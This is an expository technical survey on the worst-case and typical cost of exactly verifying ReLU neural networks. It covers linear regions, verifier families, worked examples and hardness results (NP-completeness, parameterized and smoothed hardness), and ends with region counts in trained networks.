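# Worst-case and typical cost of exactly verifying ReLU neural networks

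## Linear regions, exact verifiers and how their work is counted

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves properties of a trained network's outputs. Testing runs the network on a finite list of inputs, while a verifier covers a whole set of inputs, usually an infinite one, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Given enough time, an exact verifier (called a "complete verifier" in many papers) always either proves that a given property holds for every input in the set or returns an input that violates it.

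A ReLU network's output is a piecewise-linear function of its input. Verification is easy on any single piece, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Even so, exact verifiers often finish after examining very few cases. Researchers interpret this gap differently, partly because they use similar names for different counts.

### ReLU networks as piecewise-linear functions

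A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get a number z, called its pre-activation. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, every hidden neuron outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z; otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

An input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden neurons are on and which are off. Under a fixed pattern, each on neuron outputs its pre-activation and each off neuron outputs zero, so the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The pattern also determines where that function applies. A first-layer neuron is on exactly where one linear inequality in the input holds. Given the first layer's pattern, the second layer's pre-activations are also affine in the input and add more linear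 inequalities, and so on to the last hidden layer. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a convex set with flat sides, called an activation region. In their survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) warn that the number of linear pieces grows too quickly with network size for inspecting each one directly to be practical.

A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function, so it differs slightly from an activation region and may contain several of them. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the example of a layer whose neurons are all off. Pattern changes in earlier layers then don't affect the output, and many activation regions merge into one linear region. The paper also proves that, for generic weights, most activation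 regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close.

Papers define "linear region" differently, so a region count is hard to compare with another unless its definition is given. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in common use and traced several small errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. One of their examples, a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, has three regions by three of the definitions, and four, five and seven by the others. The seven are the activation regions, two of which have no area. The number of activation regions is always at least as large as each of the other five counts and at most 2^N, where N is the number of hidden neurons.

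### Queries

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. For an image classifier, the input set might be a box of images around a test image, and the condition might be that the correct label scores higher than every other label.

A condition can also join several clauses with "and" or "or", but this makes no difference in principle. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, append layers to the network so that it has a single output that is positive exactly when the condition holds. The verifier then needs only the sign of this output's minimum over the input set. The margin of the query is the distance of that minimum from zero or, in terms of the original network, the distance between its true worst output and the threshold in the condition. An exact verifier has to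 be right whether the margin is wide or narrow.

### Three families of exact verifier

Verifiers usually begin by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation over the input set. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, classify neurons by these bounds. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off. In both cases it is linear over the whole input set and needs no case split. The remaining neurons are called unstable. If the bounds are loose, a neuron can count as unstable even though no input in the set switches it.

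For unstable neurons a verifier can fall back on a relaxation, a convex over-estimate of what the network can output. The graph of h = max(0, z) between l and u is a bent line, and the standard linear relaxation replaces it by the triangle

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Everything is now linear, so a linear program quickly finds the largest output. If this over-estimate meets the condition, the real network does too. If it does not, the query remains open. A verifier that relies only on a relaxation stops there, while an exact verifier goes on to search.

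One family of exact verifiers comes from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique that combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLU constraints. Its solver, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample. It starts from values that violate some of the constraints and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repairing that neuron repeatedly (five times in the paper's experiments). When a branch ends in contradiction, the solver identifies the choices responsible and can undo several splits at once. In the worst case, it would split on all N neurons and have to solve 2^N linear problems.

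With mixed-integer programming, a general-purpose optimisation solver does the same search. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and add the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). The encoding is exact because these constraints force h = 0 when a = 0 and h = z when a = 1. The solver gets bounds during the search by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the constraints to the triangle above.

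Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, another SMT-based verifier, are special cases of branch and bound. A branch-and-bound verifier first bounds the query with a relaxation. If the bound does not settle the query, the verifier splits it into cases, bounds each one, and drops any that can no longer contain a counterexample. A split can fix one neuron on or off, or it can cut the input set in two. Each case that the verifier bounds is called a node. Current tools mostly replace the linear program at each node with bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds through the layers and handles many nodes in parallel on a graphics processor. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a refinement of this method that is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2025.

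### Five counts on one small network

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is enough to show how far the various counts can drift apart:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h3 = max(0, x1 + 1)
f = h1 + h2 − h3/2

Let the input set be the unit square, with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1.

Only seven of the 2^3 = 8 possible on/off patterns of the three neurons occur. Each neuron switches along a line in the plane, and the three lines are x1 + x2 = 1, x1 = x2 and x1 = −1. By the classical formula that Hanin and Rolnick quote, m lines in general position cut the plane into 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, which for m = 3 is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The missing pattern has h1 and h2 on and h3 off. If h1 and h2 are both on, then x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2, and adding these inequalities gives x1 > 1/2, but h3 is off only when x1 ≤ −1. The network computes a different affine function on each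 of the seven regions, so here the activation regions and the linear regions coincide.

The query covers only the square. The line x1 = −1 misses the square, and the other two lines are its diagonals, which divide it into four triangular regions. The pre-activations of h1 and h2 range from −1 to 1, and that of h3 ranges from 1 to 2, so only h1 and h2 are unstable. The number of unstable neurons, U, is therefore 2, and these neurons have 2^U = 4 patterns.

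| Count | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| All on/off patterns, 2^N | 8 |
| Activation regions in the whole input space | 7 |
| Activation regions that meet the input set | 4 |
| Patterns of the unstable neurons, 2^U | 4 |
| Nodes that the verifier visits | 1 or 5, depending on the threshold |

The number of regions in the square equals 2^U only by coincidence. If we narrow the square to the strip where x1 lies between 0.6 and 1, both neurons remain unstable, so 2^U is still 4. But the diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the strip, and only three regions remain because no point in the strip has both neurons off. In general, 2^U is an upper limit on the number of regions that meet the input set, and it can be much larger than that number.

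In larger networks, the gap between the number of regions and the number of possible patterns can be enormous, depending on the number of inputs. For one hidden layer of 300 neurons and five inputs, the same formula, extended to five dimensions, gives about 2 × 10^10 regions, compared with about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns. The gap disappears when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. One of the MNIST classifiers (networks that read handwritten digits) that Tjeng and colleagues tested has a single layer of 500 neurons and takes 784 pixels as input. If its switching planes are in general position, all 2^500 patterns occur somewhere in the input space. Very few inputs in that space look like digits, so a count over the whole space is a poor guide to a query on a small box around one image.

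Bounds on such a box rule out more patterns. For another of their MNIST classifiers, with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of about 121 unstable neurons per query. This reduces the number of possible patterns from 2^4804 to roughly 2^121, or about 3 × 10^36. No computer could enumerate that many either, so if the verifier finishes, it must rule out very many patterns at once.

### The same regions, one node or five

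The small example shows how it does so. The true maximum of f on the square is 0. Since f is affine on each triangle, it is enough to check the triangles' corners. There, f is −0.5 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), −0.75 at the centre, and 0 at (1, 0) and (1, 1). f attains its maximum along the whole right-hand edge.

The verifier does not have this number to begin with. At the root, the node that stands for the whole query, it uses the relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 1 for both unstable neurons, the upper sides of the triangles are

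h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2,

while h3 is exactly x1 + 1. Adding up, f ≤ x1 + 1/2 − (x1 + 1)/2 = x1/2, which is at most 0.5. The linear program attains this value, so 0.5 is the root bound.

Suppose the query is "f ≤ 0.6". The root bound proves this for all four regions at once, so the verifier stops after one node.

Now suppose the property is "f ≤ 0.3". This is also true, but the root bound of 0.5 is too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to split. Say it splits h1 first. Where h1 is off, f ≤ −x2/2, which is never above 0, so the property holds. Where h1 is on, h1 equals x1 + x2 − 1 exactly, and the relaxation of h2 gives f ≤ x1 + x2/2 − 1. This bound is still 0.5 at the corner (1, 1), so the verifier also splits h2 in this branch, which leaves nothing to relax.

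| Node | Upper bound on f | Result for "f ≤ 0.3" |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.5 | split h1 |
| h1 off | 0 | proved |
| h1 on | 0.5 | split h2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0 | proved |
| h1 on, h2 on | 0 | proved |

That makes five nodes, three of which are leaves (nodes that the verifier does not split again). Splitting both neurons everywhere would have taken seven nodes, including four leaves. The verifier avoided two nodes because it did not have to split on h2 when h1 was off. The node count is still more than 2^U = 4 because it includes the intermediate cases. When every split is in two, a search with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes, so comparing the number of nodes with the number of patterns requires allowing for a factor of about two.

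The two queries use the same network, square and regions. They differ only in the threshold, which changes the margin from 0.6 to 0.3. The verifier needs five nodes for any threshold from 0 up to but not including 0.5, and one node for any threshold of 0.5 or more. A false query can also need only one node. For "f ≤ −0.1", the linear program at the root returns a point with x1 = 1. The verifier runs the network there and gets 0, which is above −0.1, so the point is a counterexample.

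A node count depends on the verifier as well as the query, so it is not a property of the network alone. Reluplex uses a looser relaxation than the triangle. It keeps h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z but replaces the sloping upper side with the flat limit h ≤ u. On the example, this gives a root bound of 1.5, and branch and bound needs five nodes even for "f ≤ 0.6". The way the verifier splits the problem also affects the count. For "f ≤ 0.4", splitting neurons takes five nodes, while cutting the square in half at x1 = 1/2 takes three. With fresh bounds on each half, the relaxation gives about −0.08 on the left and 0.33 on the right, both below 0.4. Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96% in some instances just by tightening the bounds inside the search.

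Authors also differ in how they count nodes. Tjeng and colleagues report a median of 0 nodes for one classifier, which makes sense only if a query that the solver settles before branching counts as zero; in the example above it counts as one. The time per node also varies, so a verifier that visits fewer nodes may still take longer. On a network with three intermediate layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues put the time for fully recomputing the bounds at up to 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for their shortcut.

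### What low counts are evidence of

The literature uses two notions of cost. Worst-case cost is the work required on the hardest query of a given size. Typical-case cost is the work observed on a stated collection of networks and queries, reported as a median or a distribution. Smoothed analysis lies between the two: an adversary picks an instance, small random noise perturbs it, and the cost is the expected work on the perturbed instance.

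Experimenters set time limits, so some runs are censored, meaning they stop before the verifier finishes. A censored run gives only a lower bound on the full running time. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check one property on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it timed out on four of them. A median over the other 41 would leave out the cases that are probably hardest.

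Everyone agrees that low counts occur, but not on what they are evidence of. Katz and colleagues proved the verification problem NP-complete and concluded that poor worst-case performance is to be expected, but they also observed that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often eliminated all the others. On a strict reading of the hardness result, the easy runs show only that some instances are easy, and the next network may be a hard one.

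Hanin and Rolnick found more hopeful evidence when they counted activation regions on two-dimensional slices through small MNIST networks during training. The number of regions was roughly half the square of the number of neurons, with no exponential growth at any stage. If training tends to produce simple functions, low verification effort might reflect a general property of trained networks. The example above is a reason for caution, since verifying the same four regions can take one node or five. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) credit some of their verifier's speed to the structure of trained networks, such as sparsity and dominant activation patterns, but also write that complete methods scale poorly to large networks because the problem is NP-complete.

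A third reading is that the low counts may owe as much to the choice of networks and queries as to anything that training does by itself. One of the main sources of measurements is the competition that α,β-CROWN won. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. These benchmarks are diverse, but they are not a random sample of the networks in use, and some networks in the verification literature were trained for robustness. On this reading, the low counts support a claim about the kinds of networks and queries that people have tried, and extending it to a much larger network would take a separate argument.

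## The case that worst-case hardness sets the limit

Those who read the hardness results strictly do not accept a record of fast runs as a guarantee about the next network. They mean a guarantee that running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the query, for every query. If the time grows with the cube of the size, for example, doubling the size multiplies the time by eight, whereas with exponential growth, adding a fixed amount to the size doubles the time.

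Several theorems imply that no exact verifier, including any not yet written, can provide this guarantee. The theorems depend on assumptions about computation that researchers widely believe but nobody has proved.

### NP-completeness and its repaired proof

The question "is there an input in the set that breaks the condition?" is NP-complete, which means that it is both in the class NP and NP-hard. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A question is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every question in NP. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no NP-hard question has a polynomial-time method. The prefix "co" marks the same question with yes and no swapped, so "does the condition hold for every input in the set?" is coNP-complete. An exact verifier answers both questions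 in one run, so the two labels mean the same thing for its running time.

Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017 together with Reluplex. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof, though they saw no reason to doubt the result.

One flaw concerned the certificate, for which Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample, since anyone can run the network on that input and see that the condition fails. But an input is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that a polynomial number of digits is enough to write them down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes only one bit per neuron. A linear program can then find a counterexample with that pattern or show that there is none. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural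 Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also derives the missing bound on the digits, so the original certificate works too.

If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the number of on/off patterns is also bounded, and trying them all takes polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing which ReLUs are on and which are off. The infinite number of possible inputs does not by itself make the problem hard.

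The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. In the network, the input x_i stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x_i stands for its negation. A clause whose literals have the values a, b and c becomes

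1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clause values, and the query asks whether the sum can reach the number of clauses.

This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but the inputs can be fractions. If all of them are 1/2, the three literals of any clause add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause of every formula as true. Katz and colleagues had therefore added small subnetworks that were supposed to exclude everything except inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that these subnetworks accept every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

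max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the query requires it to be zero for each input. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile fixed the same problem in a slightly different way in an extended version of their paper.

### One hidden layer, one output and any input set

That translation produces networks with several layers and many outputs, but Sälzer and Lange concluded that the problem mostly stays hard for simpler networks. They showed that it remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases may take only three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number. Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet these requirements.

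Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved coNP-hardness for one hidden layer and one output, and their result also covers the choice of input set. They describe this case as open until then and do not cite Sälzer and Lange, who had claimed hardness for one layer and one output three years earlier. Sälzer and Lange include the conditions on input and output in each problem instance, while Froese and his co-authors fix the input set and the threshold in advance and vary only the network.

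Their construction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. Dividing the nodes into two groups cuts some of the edges, and it is NP-complete to decide whether some division cuts edges with a positive total weight. The network has one input per node and computes the sum of w_ij·|x_i − x_j| over all edges, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. Take three nodes with weights 2, −1 and −3:

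f = 2|x1 − x2| − |x1 − x3| − 3|x2 − x3|

Each node goes in one group if its input is 1 and in the other if its input is 0. At (1, 0, 0), f is 2 − 1 = 1, the total weight of the two edges between node 1 and the other nodes. At (0, 1, 0) it is −1, and at (0, 0, 1) it is −4. Froese and colleagues show that if f is positive at any input, including a fractional one, it is also positive at some input made up only of 0s and 1s.

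This network has no biases, so scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. At (0.001, 0, 0), for example, f is 0.001, which is still positive. If a counterexample exists anywhere, one also exists arbitrarily close to the origin, and biases can move the origin to any other point. The query is therefore coNP-hard for every threshold and every input set that contains a ball, however small.

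A small input set does not guarantee an easy query, which matters because most queries about image classifiers concern a small box around one image. In the construction, every hidden neuron switches exactly at the centre of the ball, so shrinking the ball never makes any of them stable. In the larger MNIST classifier of Tjeng and colleagues, however, a small box left most neurons stable, so a small input set may still make most queries easier.

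### 3-SAT with four ReLUs per clause

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an encoding of 3-SAT short enough to follow in full. It uses one hidden layer and one output, lets each input x_i range from 0 to 1, and needs no extra subnetwork to exclude fractional inputs.

Let a clause have literals with values v1, v2 and v3, where each value is x_i for a plain variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one. The clause gets three literal units and one overflow unit:

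h_j = max(0, v_j − 1/2), for j = 1, 2, 3
r = max(0, (v1 + v2 + v3)/3 − 1/3)

The literal units have output weight 2/3 and the overflow unit has output weight −1. The clause thus adds (2/3)(h1 + h2 + h3) − r to the output g. If every input is 0 or 1, only the number of true literals matters:

| True literals | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
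| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The literal units add a fixed amount for each true literal in a clause, and the overflow unit subtracts that amount for all but one of them. A true clause therefore adds exactly 1/3 to the output, and a false clause adds nothing. If an assignment leaves u of the m clauses false, the output is (m − u)/3.

The output could still be higher at some fractional input. To see that it is not, write δ for the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the sum of these distances over the three literals of a clause. Let L be the average of v1, v2 and v3. After some algebra, the total for the clause at any input is

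min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

Now round every input to 0 or 1, with 1/2 going up to 1. If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, the clause adds 1/3 after rounding. Before rounding it added at most 1/3, because the first term is never larger than that and the second only subtracts. If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, each literal was at or below 1/2, so its value equals its distance δ. Then L = D/3, the total was at most zero before rounding, and it is zero afterwards. Rounding never lowers the total of any clause, so the maximum over the whole box is

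max g = (m − u*)/3,

where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian also checked the identity numerically on 18 random formulas, whose networks had between 72 and 188 ReLUs. A mixed-integer solver found the predicted maximum each time, up to rounding error.

Two formulas, each with three variables and eight clauses, illustrate why verification is hard. The first contains every clause that can be formed by negating or not negating each of the three variables. Each assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum of g is 7/3. The assignment "all false", for instance, breaks only "X1 or X2 or X3". For the second formula, Soltanalian replaces that clause with a copy of one of the others, so "all false" satisfies every clause and the maximum is 8/3. The two networks each have 32 ReLUs and differ in only four of them, but the property "g ≤ 5/2"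 holds for the first and fails for the second.

The triangle relaxation from the previous section gives satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas the same bound at the root. When every input is 1/2, each literal unit outputs 0, but the relaxation allows it to go up to 1/4. A clause can then add (2/3)(3/4) − 1/6 = 1/3, which is as much as a true clause adds. The calculation is the same for every clause, so the root bound is always m/3.

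In the first network, fixing all the units of one variable leaves the bound at 8/3, and the bound drops to 7/3 only after the verifier fixes a second variable. The verifier therefore needs seven nodes if it splits on the literal units and carries each split over to the other units of the same variable. This search is small, and three variables have only eight assignments to try, but a formula with n variables has 2^n. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time could decide every such formula in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

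### Few inputs and many layers

In this encoding the network has as many inputs as the formula has variables, so the encoding doesn't show whether verification is hard when there are only a few inputs, as in many controllers. The eight-clause example suggests that it might be easy. All 32 of its neurons are unstable over the box, which gives 2^32 conceivable activation patterns, more than four billion. But the literal units share three switching planes, one for each variable, and the overflow units of the first formula add eight more. Eleven planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 232 regions, and a program could list them almost instantly.

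Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) analyse this approach in general in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They presented a first version at ICLR 2026 and extended it in September 2026. Here d is the number of inputs, n is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, and ℓ is the number of layers including the output layer, so there are ℓ − 1 hidden layers. Their algorithm works through the hidden layers in order. Within each region found so far, the neurons of the next layer switch along at most n planes, which cut the region into at most about n^d pieces. After all the hidden layers there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and the algorithm solves linear programs on each one to check the property.

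If d and ℓ are fixed, this is a polynomial in n, but its degree is (ℓ − 1)d. For layers of 50 neurons, the formula gives these orders of magnitude:

| Hidden layers | 1 input | 2 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 3 | 1 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^50 |

Most of these limits are too high for checking every region to be practical, although an actual network may have far fewer regions. The question is whether a better algorithm could keep the number of inputs, d, out of the exponent of n. Its running time might be 2^d·n^3, for example, which would be practical for small d even when n is large. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm like this, in which the parameter affects the running time only through a separate factor. The 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives such an algorithm for the related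 problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. It takes about (d + 1)^d steps, times a polynomial.

For verification, the 2026 paper rules it out under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n time would refute the hypothesis but would not contradict P ≠ NP, so the hypothesis is the stronger assumption. It is also known to imply that finding a clique of k nodes, all connected to one another, in a graph with n nodes requires a running time in which the exponent of n grows in proportion to k.

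Froese and colleagues turn the clique problem into a query with only k inputs. The graph's nodes come in k colours, and the task is to pick one node of each colour so that every two picked nodes are connected. Each node has its own whole number, and the input x_c selects a node of colour c by being close to that node's number. The network's output is the sum of two kinds of narrow spike, all of height 1. A node spike peaks when an input equals the number of a node of the right colour. An edge spike peaks when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two connected nodes. For a sum to identify the edge, no two pairs of nodes may have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and Froese and colleagues use a longer list of the same type. The maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists, and at least 1 less if it does not. For k = 3, the maximum is 6 with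 a clique and at most 5 without one.

Each input thus encodes a choice among many nodes, rather than between true and false as in the 3-SAT encoding. An exact verifier that ran in n^o(d) time would find cliques faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis allows. So the exponent in the running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer, and listing the regions is essentially the best method in the worst case.

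The same reduction shows that the problem is W[1]-hard. The levels W[1], W[2] and so on classify problems that researchers do not expect to be fixed-parameter tractable. They are defined by the task of switching on exactly k inputs of a Boolean circuit to make its output true, with higher levels allowing more gates with many inputs along a path through the circuit. If a W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in W[1] would be too, including the clique problem. For networks with ℓ layers, Froese and colleagues prove W[ℓ − 1]-hardness with the number of inputs as the parameter. Adding a hidden layer raises the proven hardness by one level because the extra layer can simulate another row of such gates.

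Froese and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input if the depth is unlimited. Their proof encodes several choices in the digits of that input. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the question is whether setting three of them to true satisfies it. The input 482 can then represent setting variables 4, 8 and 2 to true. The first hidden layers extract the digits one at a time, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula. By spreading the choices over several inputs and several layers, Froese and colleagues also rule out a running time whose exponent grows only with the sum of ℓ and d, so the product (ℓ − 1)d in the exponent is essentially necessary.

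How useful the guarantee is depends on the number of inputs and the number of layers. Verifying a network with two inputs and one hidden layer is guaranteed to take no more than about n^2 linear programs, which is a useful limit. With several inputs and several layers the guarantee still holds, but the table shows that it is of little practical use, and for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs it is of no use at all.

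The problem stays hard when weights are small or sparse, since the one-hidden-layer networks in these proofs have only a few non-zero weights per neuron, all of moderate size. Approximating the network's maximum to within any constant factor is just as hard in this sense. The proofs don't settle whether an exponent of c·d with c below 1 is possible. That would matter in practice, because for 100 neurons and ten inputs, halving the exponent would reduce 10^20 cases to 10^10.

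Froese and colleagues conclude that heuristics are necessary in practice. They write that avoiding the hardness would require very specific assumptions about the network's structure, and that it is unclear which assumptions would be natural or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

### Hard instances under random noise

The usual reply is that these networks are atypical. Their weights are exact fractions, and many neurons switch along exactly the same plane. Training never produces these coincidences, so a little noise in the weights might destroy them and leave only easy queries. Something similar is true of the simplex method for linear programs. It can take exponential time on carefully built examples, but smoothed analysis shows that its expected running time is polynomial after small random changes to the numbers, which explains why it is fast in practice.

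Soltanalian tests whether the same holds for exact verification. An adversary first picks any network. Each weight and bias q then becomes q + σZ, where Z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the noise level. The result is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The input box and the threshold do not change. The verifier must answer correctly for every noisy network. It is smoothed-polynomial if, for every network the adversary might pick, its expected running time is bounded by a polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ.

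The reply is correct that the plain 3-SAT encoding is too fragile to rule this out. If the best assignment to a formula leaves one clause false, the network's maximum output is only 1/3 lower than for a satisfiable formula, no matter how many clauses there are. Noise affects up to about 14 weights and biases per clause, so in a large network the combined shift would be much larger than that difference.

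Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas with a much larger gap. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. In the encoding, the maximum is m/3 for the first group and at most m/3 − m/30 for the second. A threshold of 19m/60, halfway between them, leaves a margin of at least m/60 on either side, so the margin now grows with the size of the network.

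The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, so the outcome depends on the constants. Changing a hidden weight or bias moves the output by at most twice as much, since every input is at most 1 and the output weights are limited to 2. The output weights have less influence, because a literal unit never exceeds 1/2 and an overflow unit never exceeds 2/3. Over the whole network, these influences add up to at most 23m.

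At σ = 2^−11, or 1/2048, the average size of the change in a single weight is about 0.8/2048. The average of the combined bound is therefore at most 23m × 0.8/2048, or about 0.009m. The margin is m/60, or about 0.017m, so the average noise uses at most a little over half of it. The noise could exceed its average, but it is a sum of many independent contributions, so its random variation grows only with the square root of m, while the remaining margin grows in proportion to m. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is therefore at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.0003 for the smallest formulas in the proof, which have 64 clauses.

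A smoothed-polynomial verifier would then give a fast randomised method for 3-SAT. The method would encode the formula, add the noise and run the verifier, stopping it after 100 times its expected running time. It could fail because the noise changed the answer, the verifier ran out of time or the computer's random numbers differed slightly from the normal distribution, but the total probability of failure is well below one third. BPP is the class of questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. So if an exact smoothed-polynomial verifier exists, NP is contained in BPP, which contradicts another standard assumption.

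Soltanalian also ran experiments on up to 128 copies of the eight-clause networks joined together, which illustrate which hard instances are fragile. When every copy contained an unsatisfiable formula, the noise level at which the influence bound still guaranteed the answer in half the trials stayed near σ = 0.0011 at every size. When only one copy did, that level fell from about 0.0012 for a single copy to about 0.0000085 for 128. The reply therefore holds for queries whose margin stays fixed as the network grows, but not for those whose margin grows with it, so a wide margin alone does not make a query easy.

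Unlike the older results, this one comes from a single-author technical report, dated July 2026. Soltanalian discloses substantial use of large language models to explore and audit the proof, design the experiments and draft the text. He thanks Vincent Froese for feedback, but the September 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues does not cite the report. The encoding and the comparison of margin with noise are simple enough to check by hand, as above. The argument also does not depend on this one encoding, since Soltanalian points out that networks built from graph cuts, much like those in the 2024 paper, would lead to a similar conclusion.

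He notes that the theorem is about the worst network an adversary can choose, under one particular kind of noise, and that it "does not predict verifier runtime on networks trained from a particular data distribution". Polynomial-time algorithms may still exist for networks with a fixed number of inputs, a bounded number of unstable neurons or a special architecture, and for networks whose training produces suitable margins. The noise is also small, about 0.05% of the largest original weights, so a verifier that became fast only under stronger noise would not contradict the theorem.

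All the hardness proofs in this section derive the network's weights from a formula or a graph, not from training. They show that no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network, but they leave open how often training on ordinary data produces a network that takes impractically long to verify.

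## The case that trained networks have few linear regions

Several researchers have asked how many linear regions a network has once it has been randomly initialised and trained by gradient descent. If only a few regions intersect a query's input set, the region-by-region algorithm of Froese and colleagues can answer the query with little computation.

### How depth can double the count

Deep networks can certainly have a very large number of regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, constructed networks whose region count grows exponentially with depth. Telgarsky (2015) gave a simple example with one input, a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth that needs only 3n + 4 neurons. A slightly smaller version shows the mechanism. Let every layer have two neurons and compute

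T(y) = 2·max(0, y) − 4·max(0, y − 1/2).

T rises from 0 to 1 as y goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at y = 1, so its graph is a tent with two linear pieces. The second layer applies T to the output of the first. That output equals 1/2 at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, and the graph gains a bend at each of these points, which makes four pieces. Each of the four runs between 0 and 1, so it crosses 1/2 once and the third layer splits it in two. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21 on a line.

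In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that a layer of w neurons multiplies the number of pieces along any straight segment by at most w + 1, because each neuron's pre-activation is affine on every existing piece and crosses zero there at most once. In the sawtooth, only one neuron per layer switches on or off for inputs between 0 and 1, so each layer can at most double the number of pieces. With d inputs, a separate n-layer sawtooth for each input cuts the unit cube into 2^(nd) boxes and needs 2dn neurons.

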